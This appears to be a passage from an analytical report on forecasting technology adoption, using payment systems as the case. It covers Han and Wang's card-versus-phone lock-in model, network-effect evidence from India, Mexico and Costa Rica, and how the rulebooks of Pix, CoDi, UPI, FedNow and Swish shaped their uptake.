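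The money and effort needed to start using a technology matter just as much. They depend on what people already have, and can fall sharply when a company builds the technology into something people use every day, as when it adds a payment wallet to a phone or an AI feature to office software.

### How far the evidence supports the model

The main weakness is that the 5-cent gap between phones and cards is estimated imprecisely. Han and Wang put the standard error of the phone's running cost at 0.143 percentage points, about 29 times the gap. If the true cost were one standard error higher, paying by phone would cost more than paying by card and no card holder would ever switch, while if it were one standard error lower, all card holders would switch at once. The estimate alone therefore cannot show that phone payments were only slightly better than cards.

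Adoption data let us estimate the $78,170 threshold more reliably than the wallet's joining cost or the saving. The threshold depends on the joining cost divided by the saving, so doubling both would leave predicted adoption almost unchanged. With both doubled, cutting the phone's running cost to 1.3% would still raise adoption in the richest country to about 92%. The conclusion that a modest improvement can end lock-in is therefore more reliable than the 5-cent figure, but the model isn't reliable enough to predict exactly how large the improvement has to be.

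The argument is also partly circular. In the model, few card holders switched because they had little to gain, but the estimate of that gain comes from how few of them switched. In slides for a 2024 conference, *Discussion of "Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging"*, the economist Dan Su raised a related objection to an earlier version. Su asked for more direct evidence of the mechanism and listed rival explanations, such as differences in countries' ability to adopt technology and a credit card culture.

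The 2026 version includes a check against surveys of individuals in 26 low-income countries. Applying the same rule to each country separately gives a median joining cost of $639 for cards and $445 for phone payments. This supports the assumption that a phone account is easier to get than a card, though the phone figure is two and a half times the $176 in the model. Because all 26 countries are poor, the check can't show whether card holders in rich countries haven't switched to phone payments for the reason proposed in the model.

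#### Dropped countries and a loose fit

Excluding every country below 10% means choosing the sample by the outcome the model is supposed to explain. Han and Wang justify the exclusion by saying they suspect coordination problems in those countries. They report that the pattern holds for any cut-off from 5% to 10% but becomes less smooth with cut-offs below 5%. Su also questioned the exclusion and asked whether the curve overfits the data.

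Even among the 59 remaining countries, income explains little. A regression that gives each income group its own level and slope accounts for about 15% of the variation in phone payments, or 7% after correcting for the number of variables. Doubling income goes with about 8 percentage points more adoption among poor countries and 7 points less among middle-income ones. The difference between these two slopes is statistically significant, but judging by the published standard errors, neither the fall among middle-income countries nor the rise among rich ones is significant on its own.

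Income is only a stand-in for how many people use the existing technology and how well it serves them. A forecaster should therefore look at those facts directly, which is safer than lowering an estimate just because a country has a middling income.

#### The 160-year prediction

In the model, the rise-fall-rise pattern lasts about 160 years if costs never change. The poorest card holder had an income of $3,277 and needs $78,170 before adding phone payments, a 24-fold increase that takes 160 years at 2% growth a year. Han and Wang call this illustrative and note that the model leaves out births and deaths. Young people who have never had a card would shorten the wait.

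American data since 2017 suggest that lock-in is weakening far faster than the model predicts. Toh reports that the share of consumers who had adopted Apple Pay rose from 13.2% in 2021 to 25.7% in 2025, while the share of in-store payments made with a phone rose from 5.6% to 15%. With income growth of 2% a year and constant costs, the model predicts that the share of Americans who add phone payments to their card would rise only from about 26% to 29% over those four years, so income growth can hardly be the main reason Apple Pay adoption nearly doubled.

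Something must have made phone wallets more attractive or easier to start using. Most American shops now have terminals that accept a tap from a phone, and the pandemic may have changed habits. The model can represent such changes, because each would lower either the joining cost or the running cost. But it cannot predict their timing, which mattered more than income in the United States.

### The United States, Kenya and China compared

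The United States fits the model well. At its income per head of $53,356 in the data, the formula predicts that 23% of adults would pay by phone if only wallets like Apple Pay were available, and 27% if both kinds of system were. The estimate for 2017 was 24.6%. Han and Wang (2021), in *Why Is the U.S. Lagging in Adopting Mobile Payments?*, concluded that U.S. adoption was normal for a country with so many cards.

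Americans' payment habits in shops since then are consistent with lock-in to cards. In 2024, 90% of consumers had a debit card and 82% a credit card, according to *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025). In 2025, 40% preferred to pay in person by debit card, 38% by credit card and 16% in cash. These preferences have changed little in recent years, and *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) attributes this to satisfaction with existing methods. Satisfaction is a plausible explanation, but people also keep using a method out of habit or because it pays them rewards.

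Lock-in also depends on what the payment is for. Foster and colleagues found that 71% of Americans had paid for something with a phone or tablet at least once in the previous 12 months, a figure that includes online purchases, bills and transfers to friends. Only 21.3% paid by phone in shops in 2025. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. But a card is very convenient at a till and much less so for sending a friend $20, so it makes sense that phones spread first where cards were weakest. A forecaster should look separately at what people already use for each purpose.

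With the estimated costs, the model predicts that at most about 43% of people will pay by phone in any country with an average income below $80,000, but roughly three-quarters of Kenyan adults had a mobile money account. To match Kenya, Han and Wang have to reduce the joining cost from $176 to $51. A low joining cost is plausible in a country where people could open an account at a nearby shop, but the $51 also includes the effects of everything else that made Kenya unusual, such as money sent home from the cities and the way regulators and banks treated M-Pesa. The lack of cards explains why Kenyans had much to gain from phone payments, but not why so many more of them joined than people in other countries with few cards.

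China is harder to explain because its phone payments do not fit neatly into either category. Only 1.3% of adults in the developing countries of East Asia and the Pacific, most of whom live in China, had a mobile money account in 2017, according to the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion 2018* (2018). Yet half of Chinese account owners used a phone for transactions from their account. These people had already joined a bank, which is a large part of the effort of getting a card, and they still took up phone payments.

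A likely reason is that many of them had an account but seldom paid by card. In the same group of countries, 70.6% of adults had an account, but only 33.1% had used a debit or credit card to buy something in the past year. Owning a card does not lock people in if they don't use it. Shops in China could also accept phone payments with a printed code instead of buying a terminal, and Alibaba and Tencent had their own reasons to promote phone payments. How often people use the incumbent technology is a better guide for forecasting than how many of them own it.

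### Slow switching need not mean an inefficient system

In the model, card holders who ignore phone payments are making the right choice, because they would lose more by switching than they would gain. Low adoption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a country has fallen behind.

Han and Wang measure efficiency by comparing people's welfare with what it would be if payments cost nothing. A country that uses only cash is 97.7% efficient, since cash costs 2.3% of spending. Rich countries stay ahead on this measure even after poor countries overtake them in phone payments, because most people in rich countries already use cards, which have a low running cost, while many people in poor countries still use cash. Most developing countries catch up or overtake only if their joining cost for phone payments falls to about $5.

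The gains from phone payments do go mainly to poorer countries. Counting future savings, they are worth about $125 per person where average income is around $2,100, compared with $51 at the American income level. In the very poorest countries, they are only $14 per person where average income is $300, because many people there cannot afford to join.

Users usually don't bear all the costs of how they choose to pay, so their slowness to switch may not be efficient. Most shops charge the same price however a customer pays, so customers have no reason to consider the shop's costs. Many American credit card users also earn rewards, which make the card cheaper for them than for society as a whole.

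Han and Wang extend the model to allow for uniform prices, with shop and customer each bearing about half of the running cost. Customers then get only half of the saving from switching, so too few of them switch. To match the same data, the extended model needs joining costs of $295 for a card, $88 for a phone account and $39 for a phone wallet. These are half the original estimates, so it would be a mistake to take any of the dollar amounts literally.

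In this version, a subsidy covering half of the joining cost brings the outcome close to the best possible. In 2021, Han and Wang advised against subsidising phone payments in countries such as the United States. The 2026 paper finds that a subsidy could raise welfare there too, but by less than in poor countries, where people would switch to phones from cash rather than from cards.

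## Find out who has to switch together: evidence on coordination problems

In Han and Wang's model, people decide whether to pay by phone based only on their own costs and income, regardless of whether anyone else does. That assumption is reasonable for a phone wallet that works on terminals shops already have, but poor for a new app that nobody has yet. A forecaster needs a model in which people's choices depend on one another for the low-use countries that Han and Wang left out.

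### A payment app with two stable outcomes

Suppose that an app for paying other people is worth $10 a month to someone who can pay everybody with it, and $10 × *s* a month when a share *s* of the population uses it. For 5% of people, who enjoy new apps, using it is no trouble, and another 5% will never use it. For the other 90%, the trouble is equivalent to paying between $2 and $6 a month, spread evenly over that range. Each month, people look at how many used the app the month before, and they use it if it is worth the trouble.

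When *s* is between 20% and 60%, the next month's share is

*s_next = 0.05 + 0.9 × (10s − 2)/4*

Below 20%, the app is worth less than $2 and only the enthusiasts use it. Above 60%, everyone uses it except the 5% who never will.

The share stays constant at 5%, 32% and 95%. At 32%, the app is worth $3.20, which is enough for 30% of the middle group. Those people make up 27% of the population, and the enthusiasts bring the total back to 32%. But a one-point rise or fall from there leads to a 2.25-point rise or fall the next month. So 32% is a tipping point, and the share ends up at either 5% or 95%.

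The table follows two countries that have the same app and the same kinds of people, but start four points apart.

| Month | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

A promotion that one bank ran for a few weeks might explain the difference in the last row. Someone who saw only that row would probably look for a deeper difference between the two populations, such as trust in banks or love of gadgets.

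A temporary push can have a permanent effect for the same reason. Suppose the app is stuck at 5% of people, and a cash shortage or a government bonus makes it worth $2 a month more to everybody. Use rises to 16% after one month and 42% after two. If the push stops then, use still climbs to 95%, because it is already above the tipping point. A stronger push of $2.50 that lasts only one month raises use to 27.5%, but use then sinks back to 5%. The weaker push succeeds because it lasts long enough for the first users to attract others.

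The starting point matters as well. In a region with 8% enthusiasts and 87% in the middle group, the one-month push of $2.50 raises use to 36%. That is above this region's tipping point of 30%, so use keeps rising to 95%, while in the neighbouring region it falls back to 5%.

Improving the app lowers the tipping point. If the trouble of using it falls by the equivalent of $1 a month for the middle group, the tipping point drops from 32% to 14%. If it falls by more than $1.50, the low-adoption outcome disappears and the app spreads without outside help.

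Network effects do not always produce a tipping point. If the trouble ranged evenly from nothing to $10 for the middle group, each extra percentage point of users would bring in only another 0.9 of a point, and every country would drift towards 50% wherever it started. A tipping point requires many people who would join at roughly the same level of adoption, so that a small increase in users leads to a larger one.

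### A short cash shortage with a lasting effect

The closest real case of a temporary push is India's withdrawal of banknotes. On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4% of currency in circulation by value. People could deposit old notes, but banks had too few new ones to hand out, and cash in circulation fell by almost half in November. By February 2017, cash was about as easy to get as before.

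Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied the country's largest digital wallet, using records from about a million shops between May 2016 and June 2017. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. The number of wallet payments grew by more than 150% in the first week after the announcement. Apart from a small dip in February, use did not fall when cash returned.

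Government campaigns for electronic payment could also have increased its use nationwide, so Crouzet and colleagues compared 512 districts where the cash shortage differed in severity. New notes reached the public through "chest banks", commercial banks that store and distribute currency for the central bank. People had more trouble getting cash where these banks held a smaller share of local deposits. The chest bank system was decades old and had not been designed with digital wallets in mind. But the harder-hit districts were also smaller and more rural, so the comparison depends on statistical controls for such differences.

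In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by 55% more, and the number of shops using the wallet by 20% more. Nearly all of the effect came from the most exposed 40% of districts, as we would expect if a shortage has to reach a certain severity before it leads to adoption. New shops kept joining at a higher rate in the more exposed districts through the spring, well after the shortage had ended.

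The response was stronger near cities where many shops already used the wallet. For every 50 kilometres further from such a city, the value of payments rose by about 19% less. This estimate compared districts in the same state and controlled for distance from the state capital.

Crouzet and colleagues then fitted a model in which a shop that relies on cash earns 1 in normal times, and a shop that uses the wallet earns *0.974 + 0.062X*, where *X* is the share of shops using it. A shop with the wallet earns 2.6% less than a cash shop if no others use it and 3.6% more if all do. Earnings are equal when 42% of shops use the wallet, but the tipping point is slightly different because shops in the model also consider how many others will join later. Where no shop used the wallet, cash sales had to fall by 14.2% before any would start to switch, and the estimated fall was 21.5%.

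In the fitted model, the share of shops using the wallet rises by about 6.5 percentage points by May 2017. Without network effects, the rise would have been about 3 points smaller and already fading. If the government had replaced the notes within one month rather than three, the rise would have been only about 1 point.

In the model, a long, mild shortage also raises use more than a short, severe one. A shortage half as severe that faded half as fast would have caused about the same total loss of cash, but would have raised use by 7.8 points after three years instead of 6.4. The paper's introduction says that such a shortage would also have reduced the differences between districts, but its results show slightly larger differences, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points compared with 18.6.

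#### What else could explain India

If joining takes a one-off effort, shops that have already made it could stay after a shock. But that would not explain why new shops kept joining after cash returned, or why the response was stronger near cities with many users. Lower prices are an unlikely explanation because the wallet was already free. Indians did not turn away from cash in general either, since withdrawals from cash machines soon returned to their old level.

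Learning is harder to rule out. Shops that already used the wallet in October 2016 had little left to learn about it, yet their transactions doubled by the following May. And if news of the wallet had spread by word of mouth, the response should have been stronger in districts where people were better connected on Facebook or mostly spoke the same language, but it wasn't. Shoppers may still have discovered during the shortage that they liked the wallet and kept using it, which would also have raised transactions at shops that already accepted it and given other shops a reason to join.

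In an online survey of about 430 Indians who took up electronic payments at the time, 75% said growing use by shops or customers was an important reason. Only 44% mentioned learning about electronic payments from friends or family. The sample was not representative, and respondents could choose several reasons.

In the model, network effects would still account for about a quarter of the rise if people's view of cash had taken 240 days to recover rather than 90. They plausibly explain between a quarter and a half of it. The study is good evidence that adoption reinforced itself, but the wallet was still far from universal when the data ended, so the study does not show how widely it would eventually be used.

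### When shoppers move first

The Indian shortage hit shops and shoppers at the same time, which makes it hard to see how one group influenced the other. In Mexico, a government program directly affected only some shoppers. Between 2009 and 2012, it gave debit cards to about a million poor households that already received Prospera welfare payments through bank accounts. *Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins 2024) found that this raised card ownership among other consumers by 21%.

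The government issued the cards in 259 towns and cities at different times. In the median town or city, the share of households with a card rose from 36% to 54% in a week. The working paper of the same title (Higgins, 2022) compares places that had received the cards with places that had not yet received them. The timing was unrelated to earlier trends in card use, cash machines or wages.

A corner shop had good reason to wait to accept cards until enough customers had them. One large bank charged $27 a month for a card terminal unless the shop took at least $2,000 a month in card payments, and about 95% of corner shops would have taken less than that. The fee would have been 3.2% of the median shop's total sales.

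After the welfare cards arrived, the number of corner shops with a terminal rose by 3% within two months and by 18% within two years. Card acceptance did not change among supermarkets, nearly all of which already took cards. The number of cards from other banks then rose too, and was 19% higher after about six months and 28% higher after two years. Nearly all of these cards must have belonged to other consumers, because only 6% of the welfare recipients had an account at another bank.

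The richest fifth of households, many of whom already had cards, moved about 13% of their supermarket spending to corner shops. Corner shops' sales rose by 6% and their profits by 19% in places that received the cards early, compared with places that received them late.

Higgins tested several other explanations for the rise in card ownership:

- If people had merely learned from neighbours that cards were useful, the effect should have been larger in places with closer social ties, but it was about the same.
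- The number of other consumers' cards rose by 49% within two years in places with few cash machines, where it matters more whether a shop takes cards. In places with many machines, it rose by only about 10%.
- The effect was large in places where welfare recipients made a relatively small share of their card payments at supermarkets, which already took cards. In places where that share was higher, the estimated effect was much smaller and not statistically significant, although people could have learned about cards from the recipients in either kind of place.
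- Banks did not cut the fees they charged shops, and they already had to offer a free basic account with a debit card.

These comparisons make it unlikely that learning was the only cause, though Higgins thinks it probably contributed. Recipients kept their cards, so the push was permanent for them, and the study cannot show whether new habits would have outlasted a temporary one. It also does not show a country tipping into widespread adoption. About 26% of corner shops had a terminal beforehand, and an 18% increase would bring that to only about 31%.

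Higgins also surveyed 1,760 corner shop owners in places that had not received the cards. Among those without a terminal, 69% expected that getting one would not raise their profits, and at most 16% expected a gain as large as the one in places that did receive cards. These answers are consistent with a coordination problem, since a terminal is worth little until more customers have cards.

But Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, notes in its summary of the study that the owners may have been wrong. Only 28% of owners without a terminal thought it would attract customers, while 51% of those with one said it had. The gap may also exist because the shops with the most to gain got terminals first. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting, because an information campaign can correct a mistaken belief but cannot give customers cards.

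### Whose choices matter to whom

A national user share can be misleading if people mostly pay a small circle of others. Costa Rica's central bank launched SINPE Móvil, a phone payment service, in 2015, and more than 60% of adults used it by 2021. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, linked its transaction records to data on families, employers and neighbourhoods, and found that 75% of transactions were between relatives, co-workers or neighbours. A workplace or an extended family can therefore pass its own tipping point while the national share is still low.

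In the model, a user's benefit from the app is *x(θ₀ + θₙN)*, where *N* is the share of people who have it, *x* is how much use this person has for it, and *θₙ* is the strength of the network effect. Joining has a fixed cost and *x* changes randomly over time, so many people wait until they need the app more or until more people have it. This makes adoption gradual. If too few people have the app at the start, it is possible that nobody else will ever join. Use can also stay constant at either of two levels, but the lower one is unstable, like the 32% in the example above.

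Here the same starting point can lead to different futures, depending on what people expect others to do. The Indian model has only one possible path, because unpredictable changes in the supply of cash affect all shops at once. If expectations matter as much as they do in the Costa Rican model, a credible announcement could start adoption before anything else changes.

To measure the network effect, Alvarez and colleagues followed workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and moved to workplaces where more or fewer of their coworkers used the app. They looked separately at workers who already had the app before the layoff. These workers knew how it worked, so learning could hardly explain any increase in their use when more of their coworkers had it. The researchers call the estimated effect sizable, and Alvarez, Argente and colleagues still describe it that way in the 2026 version. In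 their fitted model, the best subsidy would bring the whole population onto the app.

The main remaining doubt is that similar people end up in the same workplaces. Crouzet's discussion slides, which share the paper's title, *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, show how this sorting can look like influence. If use depended only on age, and people associated mostly with others their own age, a simple regression would find that each person's use matched that of their circle one for one, even though nobody influenced anyone. A layoff forces people to leave a job, but they still choose the next one, and a young programmer may well move to another company full of young programmers.

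Crouzet also asks how the model separates learning from network effects, since it needs both to reproduce the app's gradual spread. If the network effect is overestimated, the recommended subsidy will be too large. The Costa Rican study is therefore better evidence about who uses the app with whom than about how much the whole population would gain from the subsidy.

### Is it stuck, slow or unwanted?

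A payment service used by 5% of adults after three years may be stuck below a tipping point, spreading slowly, or unwanted by most people. The national share alone is not enough to determine which. The table shows what to expect in each case, based on the models and the three studies.

| What to look at | Stuck below a tipping point | Merely slow | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in similar towns or workplaces | High in a few, close to zero in most | Rising in nearly all | Low in all |
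| New users after a temporary push ends | Keep arriving where use was already highest | Return to the earlier rate | Few, and many existing users leave |
| Effect of a larger push | Small up to a point, then very large | Roughly in proportion | Small and short-lived |
| Use by existing users when people around them join | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Reasons non-users give | "Nobody I deal with has it" | "I haven't got round to it" | "What I have is fine" |

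The second row is the most informative because other causes are unlikely to produce the same pattern. Promotions, strikes at cash-machine operators and natural disasters can serve as the push. The forecaster should count new users, not total users, in the months afterwards, and compare places that had many users before the push with places that had few.

Differences between towns are weaker evidence of a tipping point. In *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found that younger Indians were more willing to use new ways to pay, which gave businesses with young customers more reason to accept them. A student town could therefore be far ahead in adoption without any tipping point, so the towns compared must have similar age structures.

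Customer requests are useful early evidence in a two-sided market. Among Mexican corner shops with a card terminal, 93% had customers ask to pay by card before the shop got the terminal, and 65% had lost sales because they couldn't take cards. Among shops without a terminal, the figures were 35% and 18%. When such requests become more common, shops may be about to get terminals even if the number of terminals has hardly changed.

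A forecaster with access to a survey can also tell some respondents how many others use the technology and see whether their plans change. Cullen (2025) did this with about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey. Firms that learned how many competitors used robots planned to use more robots themselves, but the effect for AI was not significant.

If the evidence suggests a tipping point, a single central estimate is a poor forecast. In the app example, a 30% chance of a successful push gives an average forecast of 32%, the level where use is least likely to stay. A better forecast gives separate probabilities for the low and high outcomes, based on who could provide a push and how long they would keep it up.

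## Find out who sets the rules: instant payments in Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, India and the United States

Whoever sets the rules of a payment system can promote it for as long as necessary, whereas a cash shortage ends after a few months. They can order banks to join, limit the banks' fees or make it easy to sign up.

The table compares six fast payment systems that do nearly the same job under very different rulebooks.

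| System | Owner | Who takes part | Cost to individuals | How people enrol | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix (Brazil, 2020) | Central bank | Compulsory for large institutions, open to non-banks | Free | Register a key, such as a phone number, in a bank's app | 148 million users in 2025 |
| SINPE Móvil (Costa Rica, 2015) | Central bank | All major banks, open to non-banks | Free up to about $200 a day | Link a phone number to an account | Over 80% of people above 15 in 2025 |
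| CoDi (Mexico, 2019) | Central bank | Banks only, compulsory for all but the smallest | Free | Activate it in a bank's app | 2–3% active use |
| UPI (India, 2016) | A company that banks and the central bank govern jointly | Voluntary, open to non-bank apps | Free | Link a phone number to an account | About 20 billion payments a month in August 2025 |
| FedNow (United States, 2023) | Central bank | Voluntary, banks and credit unions only | Each bank decides | Only through a bank that offers it | About 800 of over 10,000 institutions by July 2024 |
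| Swish (Sweden, 2012) | Private banks | Voluntary, banks only | Usually free | Link a phone number to an account | More payments per head than SINPE Móvil in a 2024 comparison |

The uptake figures come in different units, so they show which systems took off but not their exact order.

### Brazil ordered its large banks to join

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. It runs the system and writes the rules, and it required the 38 institutions with more than 500,000 accounts to take part. More than 700 others joined voluntarily at launch, according to *Payment technology complementarities and their consequences on the banking sector* (Sampaio and Ornelas, 2024).

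The order to the 38 probably helped persuade the 700 to join. A payment goes through only if both people's banks take part. If participating banks hold a share *p* of all accounts, two account holders picked at random can pay each other with probability *p*². With half of all accounts in the system, that is one pair in four, and with 90% it is about four in five. Small banks can't reach this coverage by themselves, however many join. But once the large banks are in, most of the country can't pay a small bank's customers in the usual way if that bank stays out.

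The Federal Reserve let banks choose whether to join FedNow, its instant payment system. When it opened in July 2023, 35 of more than 10,000 financial institutions had joined, and a year later about 800 had. The largest American banks held back, so coverage was also low by number of accounts. Voluntary membership may explain the slow start, but so may Americans' lock-in to cards.

Signing up for Pix is easy. A customer registers a phone number, email address, tax number or random code as a key, and anyone who enters that key in their own bank's app can pay them. *Let's talk about Pix*, from ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digital policy, notes that users found Pix in apps they already had, next to the older ways to pay. Banks may not charge individuals to use Pix. Merchants pay 0.22% on average, compared with 2.2% for credit cards, according to *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets,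 and Wage Inequality* (2026).

In little over a year, 67% of Brazilian adults signed up for Pix. In *Central banks, the monetary system and public payment infrastructures*, Duarte, Frost and colleagues (2022) attribute this mainly to two factors: large banks had to take part, and the central bank both runs the system and sets its rules. Central bank surveys described in Carta de Notícias' *Pix já é a forma de pagamento mais usada no Brasil* measured use rather than sign-ups, and found that 46% of the population used Pix in 2021, only months after the launch, and 76.4% in 2024.

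Since then, most of the growth has come from people using Pix more often. Sampaio and Ornelas count 149 million people who had used Pix by December 2023, and Grupo Amanhã's *Pix movimentou mais de R$ 35 trilhões em 2025* (2026) counts 148 million who used it during 2025. Between those two years, annual payments rose from 42 billion to about 80 billion, or from roughly 280 to 540 per user. Pix had 154 million users by November 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Pix faz 6 anos com 154 mi de usuários* (2026). In the first half of that year, it carried 55.2% of all payments in Brazil, according to Morales's *Brazil's Pix Handles 55% of All Payments* (2026).

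Compulsory membership has also caused diplomatic problems. CashEssentials' *The Pix Revolution* reports that US officials cited it when they announced tariffs on Brazil in July 2026.

### Costa Rica had good rules for five years before anything happened

Five years before Pix, SINPE Móvil already had most of what made Pix attractive. In *Fast payments and banking*, Araujo, Cantú and colleagues (2024) describe how Costa Rica's central bank set it up. Customers link a bank account to a phone number and can then send money from an app, a website or by text message. All major banks take part. They agreed to let the central bank merge their lists of customers' phone numbers into a single registry, which made the system interoperable, meaning that customers of different providers can pay one another directly. Money moves directly between bank accounts, so nobody has to top up a separate wallet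 first.

For years, hardly anyone in Costa Rica used SINPE Móvil. Costa Ricans made 6 million payments with it in 2019, about one per person. Then the pandemic closed shops, and many households tried the service for the first time to pay for grocery and meal deliveries. They made 506 million payments in 2023. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Hits Record Digital Payment Use as Cash Declines* (2026) reports 747.5 million in 2025.

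The share of people over 15 who actively used the service rose from 52% at the end of 2022 to 76% by mid-2024. In a later version of the study, Araujo puts it above 80% for 2025.

The main rules were much the same in 2021 as in 2019, so they can't explain why use took off when it did. Araujo and colleagues credit the lockdowns and a delayed network effect. The network effect fits Alvarez and colleagues' finding that people used the app more when others around them did. Accounts had also become easier to open, because in 2016 the central bank allowed simplified ones that required only an identity document. The share of people over 15 with an account rose from 64.8% in 2017 to 92.0% in 2024, according to Costa Rica's submission in the OECD's *Competition in Mobile Payment Services* (2025), though the two figures come from different sources.

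A forecaster who looked only at SINPE Móvil's rules in 2015 would have expected it to succeed about five years before it did. In 2019, extending the trend would have led to a forecast of failure.

### How quickly adoption reaches poorer people

*Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption* (Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico, using records of individual transactions and data on the people who made them. Brazil's Pix reached about 60% of adults in a year and Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil about 80% by 2024, but active use of Mexico's CoDi stayed at 2–3%. Far more Mexicans registered for CoDi than ever paid with it.

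Argente and colleagues argue that a payment app replaces cash on a large scale only if adoption spreads quickly from the affluent people who usually start using it to people with lower incomes, a pattern they call a "rapid low income-gradient". Pix and SINPE Móvil reached nearly all income groups within five years, while most of CoDi's few users still have high incomes. For Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil, the five years should probably be counted from 2020, when use took off, because so few people used it before then.

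In a made-up example, 20% of people in each of two countries use a new app after one year and 30% after two.

| Share of people using the app | Both countries, year 1 | Country A, year 2 | Country B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Second fifth | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Middle fifth | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Fourth fifth | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Poorest fifth | 5% | 18% | 5% |
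| Everyone | 20% | 30% | 30% |

In Country A, the gap between the richest and poorest fifths shrinks from 35 to 27 points. In Country B it grows to 65, and nearly all the new users come from the richest two fifths. If adoption rises to 90% in those two groups and stays where it is in the other three, Country B will level off at 44%. Country A shows no sign of such a limit. Forecasters can therefore use the income breakdown to spot a possible low ceiling while the national curves are still identical.

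The gradient is less useful as an explanation of success, because widespread use guarantees that many poorer people have joined. If 76.4% of Brazilians use Pix, then at least 41% of the poorest two-fifths must use it, even if everyone richer does. Calling the gradient a cause of mass adoption would therefore be close to circular. It is more interesting to ask what makes the gradient low.

Argente and colleagues name four causes: low adoption costs, strong network effects, coordinated integration by banks and other providers, and early efforts to make people aware of the service.

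#### Low costs

The cost of joining matters most to the poor. In Han and Wang's model, 38% of people in a country with an average income of $2,000 are too poor to benefit when joining costs $176. The share falls to 13% when the cost is $51, the figure that fits Kenya.

But CoDi was also free, so the more likely difference is the effort it took to use. CoDi was built mainly around scanning QR codes, and Mexico launched a separate service for sending money to a phone number, DiMo, only in 2023, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. CoDi also offered payments to phone numbers, so the problem may have been how well that option worked in practice.

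#### Network effects

Sampaio and Ornelas compared Brazilian municipalities with similar flood risk, some of which happened to be flooded. The number of active Pix users rose by more than 3% after a flood, as people elsewhere sent money to those affected. Transfers between people in different municipalities were still 2–4% higher a year later. Banks everywhere had already joined Pix, so a change in supply is unlikely to explain these increases.

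CoDi was already available in Mexico when the pandemic began, yet it didn't take off as SINPE Móvil did. A shock like this seems to increase adoption only when a service is easy to start using and enough other people can receive money on it.

#### Integration by banks

Mexico's central bank also required all but the smallest banks to support CoDi, so compulsion alone doesn't easily explain Pix's success. A bank can obey such a rule and still hide the service three menus deep in its app. In Brazil, Pix appeared alongside ordinary transfers, and non-banks could offer it too, whereas only banks could offer CoDi.

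#### Awareness and what people already had

Awareness is the hardest of the four to assess. A campaign that coincides with free payments and a good app also gets credit for their effects, and people hear about a popular service from their friends as well.

Argente and colleagues' list is also consistent with an explanation based on the incumbent technology. CoDi may have offered Mexicans with bank accounts too little that was new, because they could already send money quickly through SPEI, the central bank's older transfer system, on which CoDi runs. Fewer Mexicans than Brazilians had a bank account, which limited how many could use CoDi, but even among account holders, few used it.

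Three countries, with two successes and one failure, are too few to show which of the four causes mattered most. They do show that a public owner, free payments and compulsory membership for banks are not enough, because Mexico had all three and still failed.

### India and Sweden did it without ordering banks to join

In India, banks and the central bank jointly make the rules for UPI through the National Payments Corporation of India, a company they created for the purpose. Banks join voluntarily, and non-bank companies can offer UPI in their own apps. Large technology firms have competed hard for its users. Across UPI and an older system, India made 48.6 billion fast payments in 2022, more than any other country. The banknote withdrawal, which came only months after UPI's launch, helped it grow early on.

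Swish is a stronger counterexample to the idea that fast payments need a public owner. Private Swedish banks own and run the app and the system that settles the payments. No law made them join, and non-banks may not take part. Even so, Araujo and colleagues rank Swish above SINPE Móvil in payments per head, behind only Pix and Thailand's PromptPay among the systems they selected.

A few large banks hold most of Sweden's accounts, and they built Swish together. A small group of banks can agree to do what Brazil's central bank had to impose by rule, but agreement would be much harder among the thousands of banks in the United States. The share of accounts in the system at launch therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether the banks joined by order or by agreement.

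### What a regression across 13 jurisdictions can tell us

Writers of case studies can pick the cases that suit their argument. Frost, Koo Wilkens and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Fast payments*, which reports a regression for the BIS. It covers 13 jurisdictions from April 2001 to December 2023, including Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, India and Sweden but not the United States. Most of the systems started well after 2001, so the regression has 1,030 monthly observations, an average of about 79 per jurisdiction.

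The regression has this form:

*ΔF(i,t) = β·X(i,t) + ρ·ΔF(i,t−1) + country effect + year effect + error*

*F(i,t)* is the number of fast payments per person in country *i* in month *t*, and *Δ* is the change from the month before. *X* stands for the design features, and *β* for their estimated effects. The country effect absorbs anything about a country that stays constant, such as its legal tradition. The year effect absorbs anything that affects all countries alike in a given year.

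| Design feature | Associated difference in payments per person |
|---|---|
| Non-banks may take part | +3.5% |
| One more use, such as paying bills | +2% |
| One more link to a foreign system | +2% |
| Public ownership | +1.8% |
| Banks settle with each other in real time rather than in batches | Not significant |

People in the sample make an average of five payments per month, so 1.8% is 0.09 of a payment. That is tiny compared with the differences that need explaining. For example, use of SINPE Móvil grew more than 80-fold between 2019 and 2023 under the same owner.

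Frost and colleagues describe these effects as increases in the number of payments, but their equation explains the monthly change in that number. Taken literally, a feature worth 0.09 of a payment would add that amount every month, and after five years the total would be 5.4 payments per person per month, more than the sample average. A forecaster would have to settle which reading is right before using these effects in a model, because after five years the two differ by a factor of 60.

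#### Ownership hardly ever changes

A deeper problem with the estimate for public ownership is that the model can't separate it from the country effects when ownership never changes within a country. Suppose payments per person grow by 0.3 a month in a country whose system has always been public, and by 0.1 a month in one whose system has always been private. The model fits the data equally well whether public ownership adds 0.2, adds nothing or subtracts 0.5, because the country effects can adjust to match.

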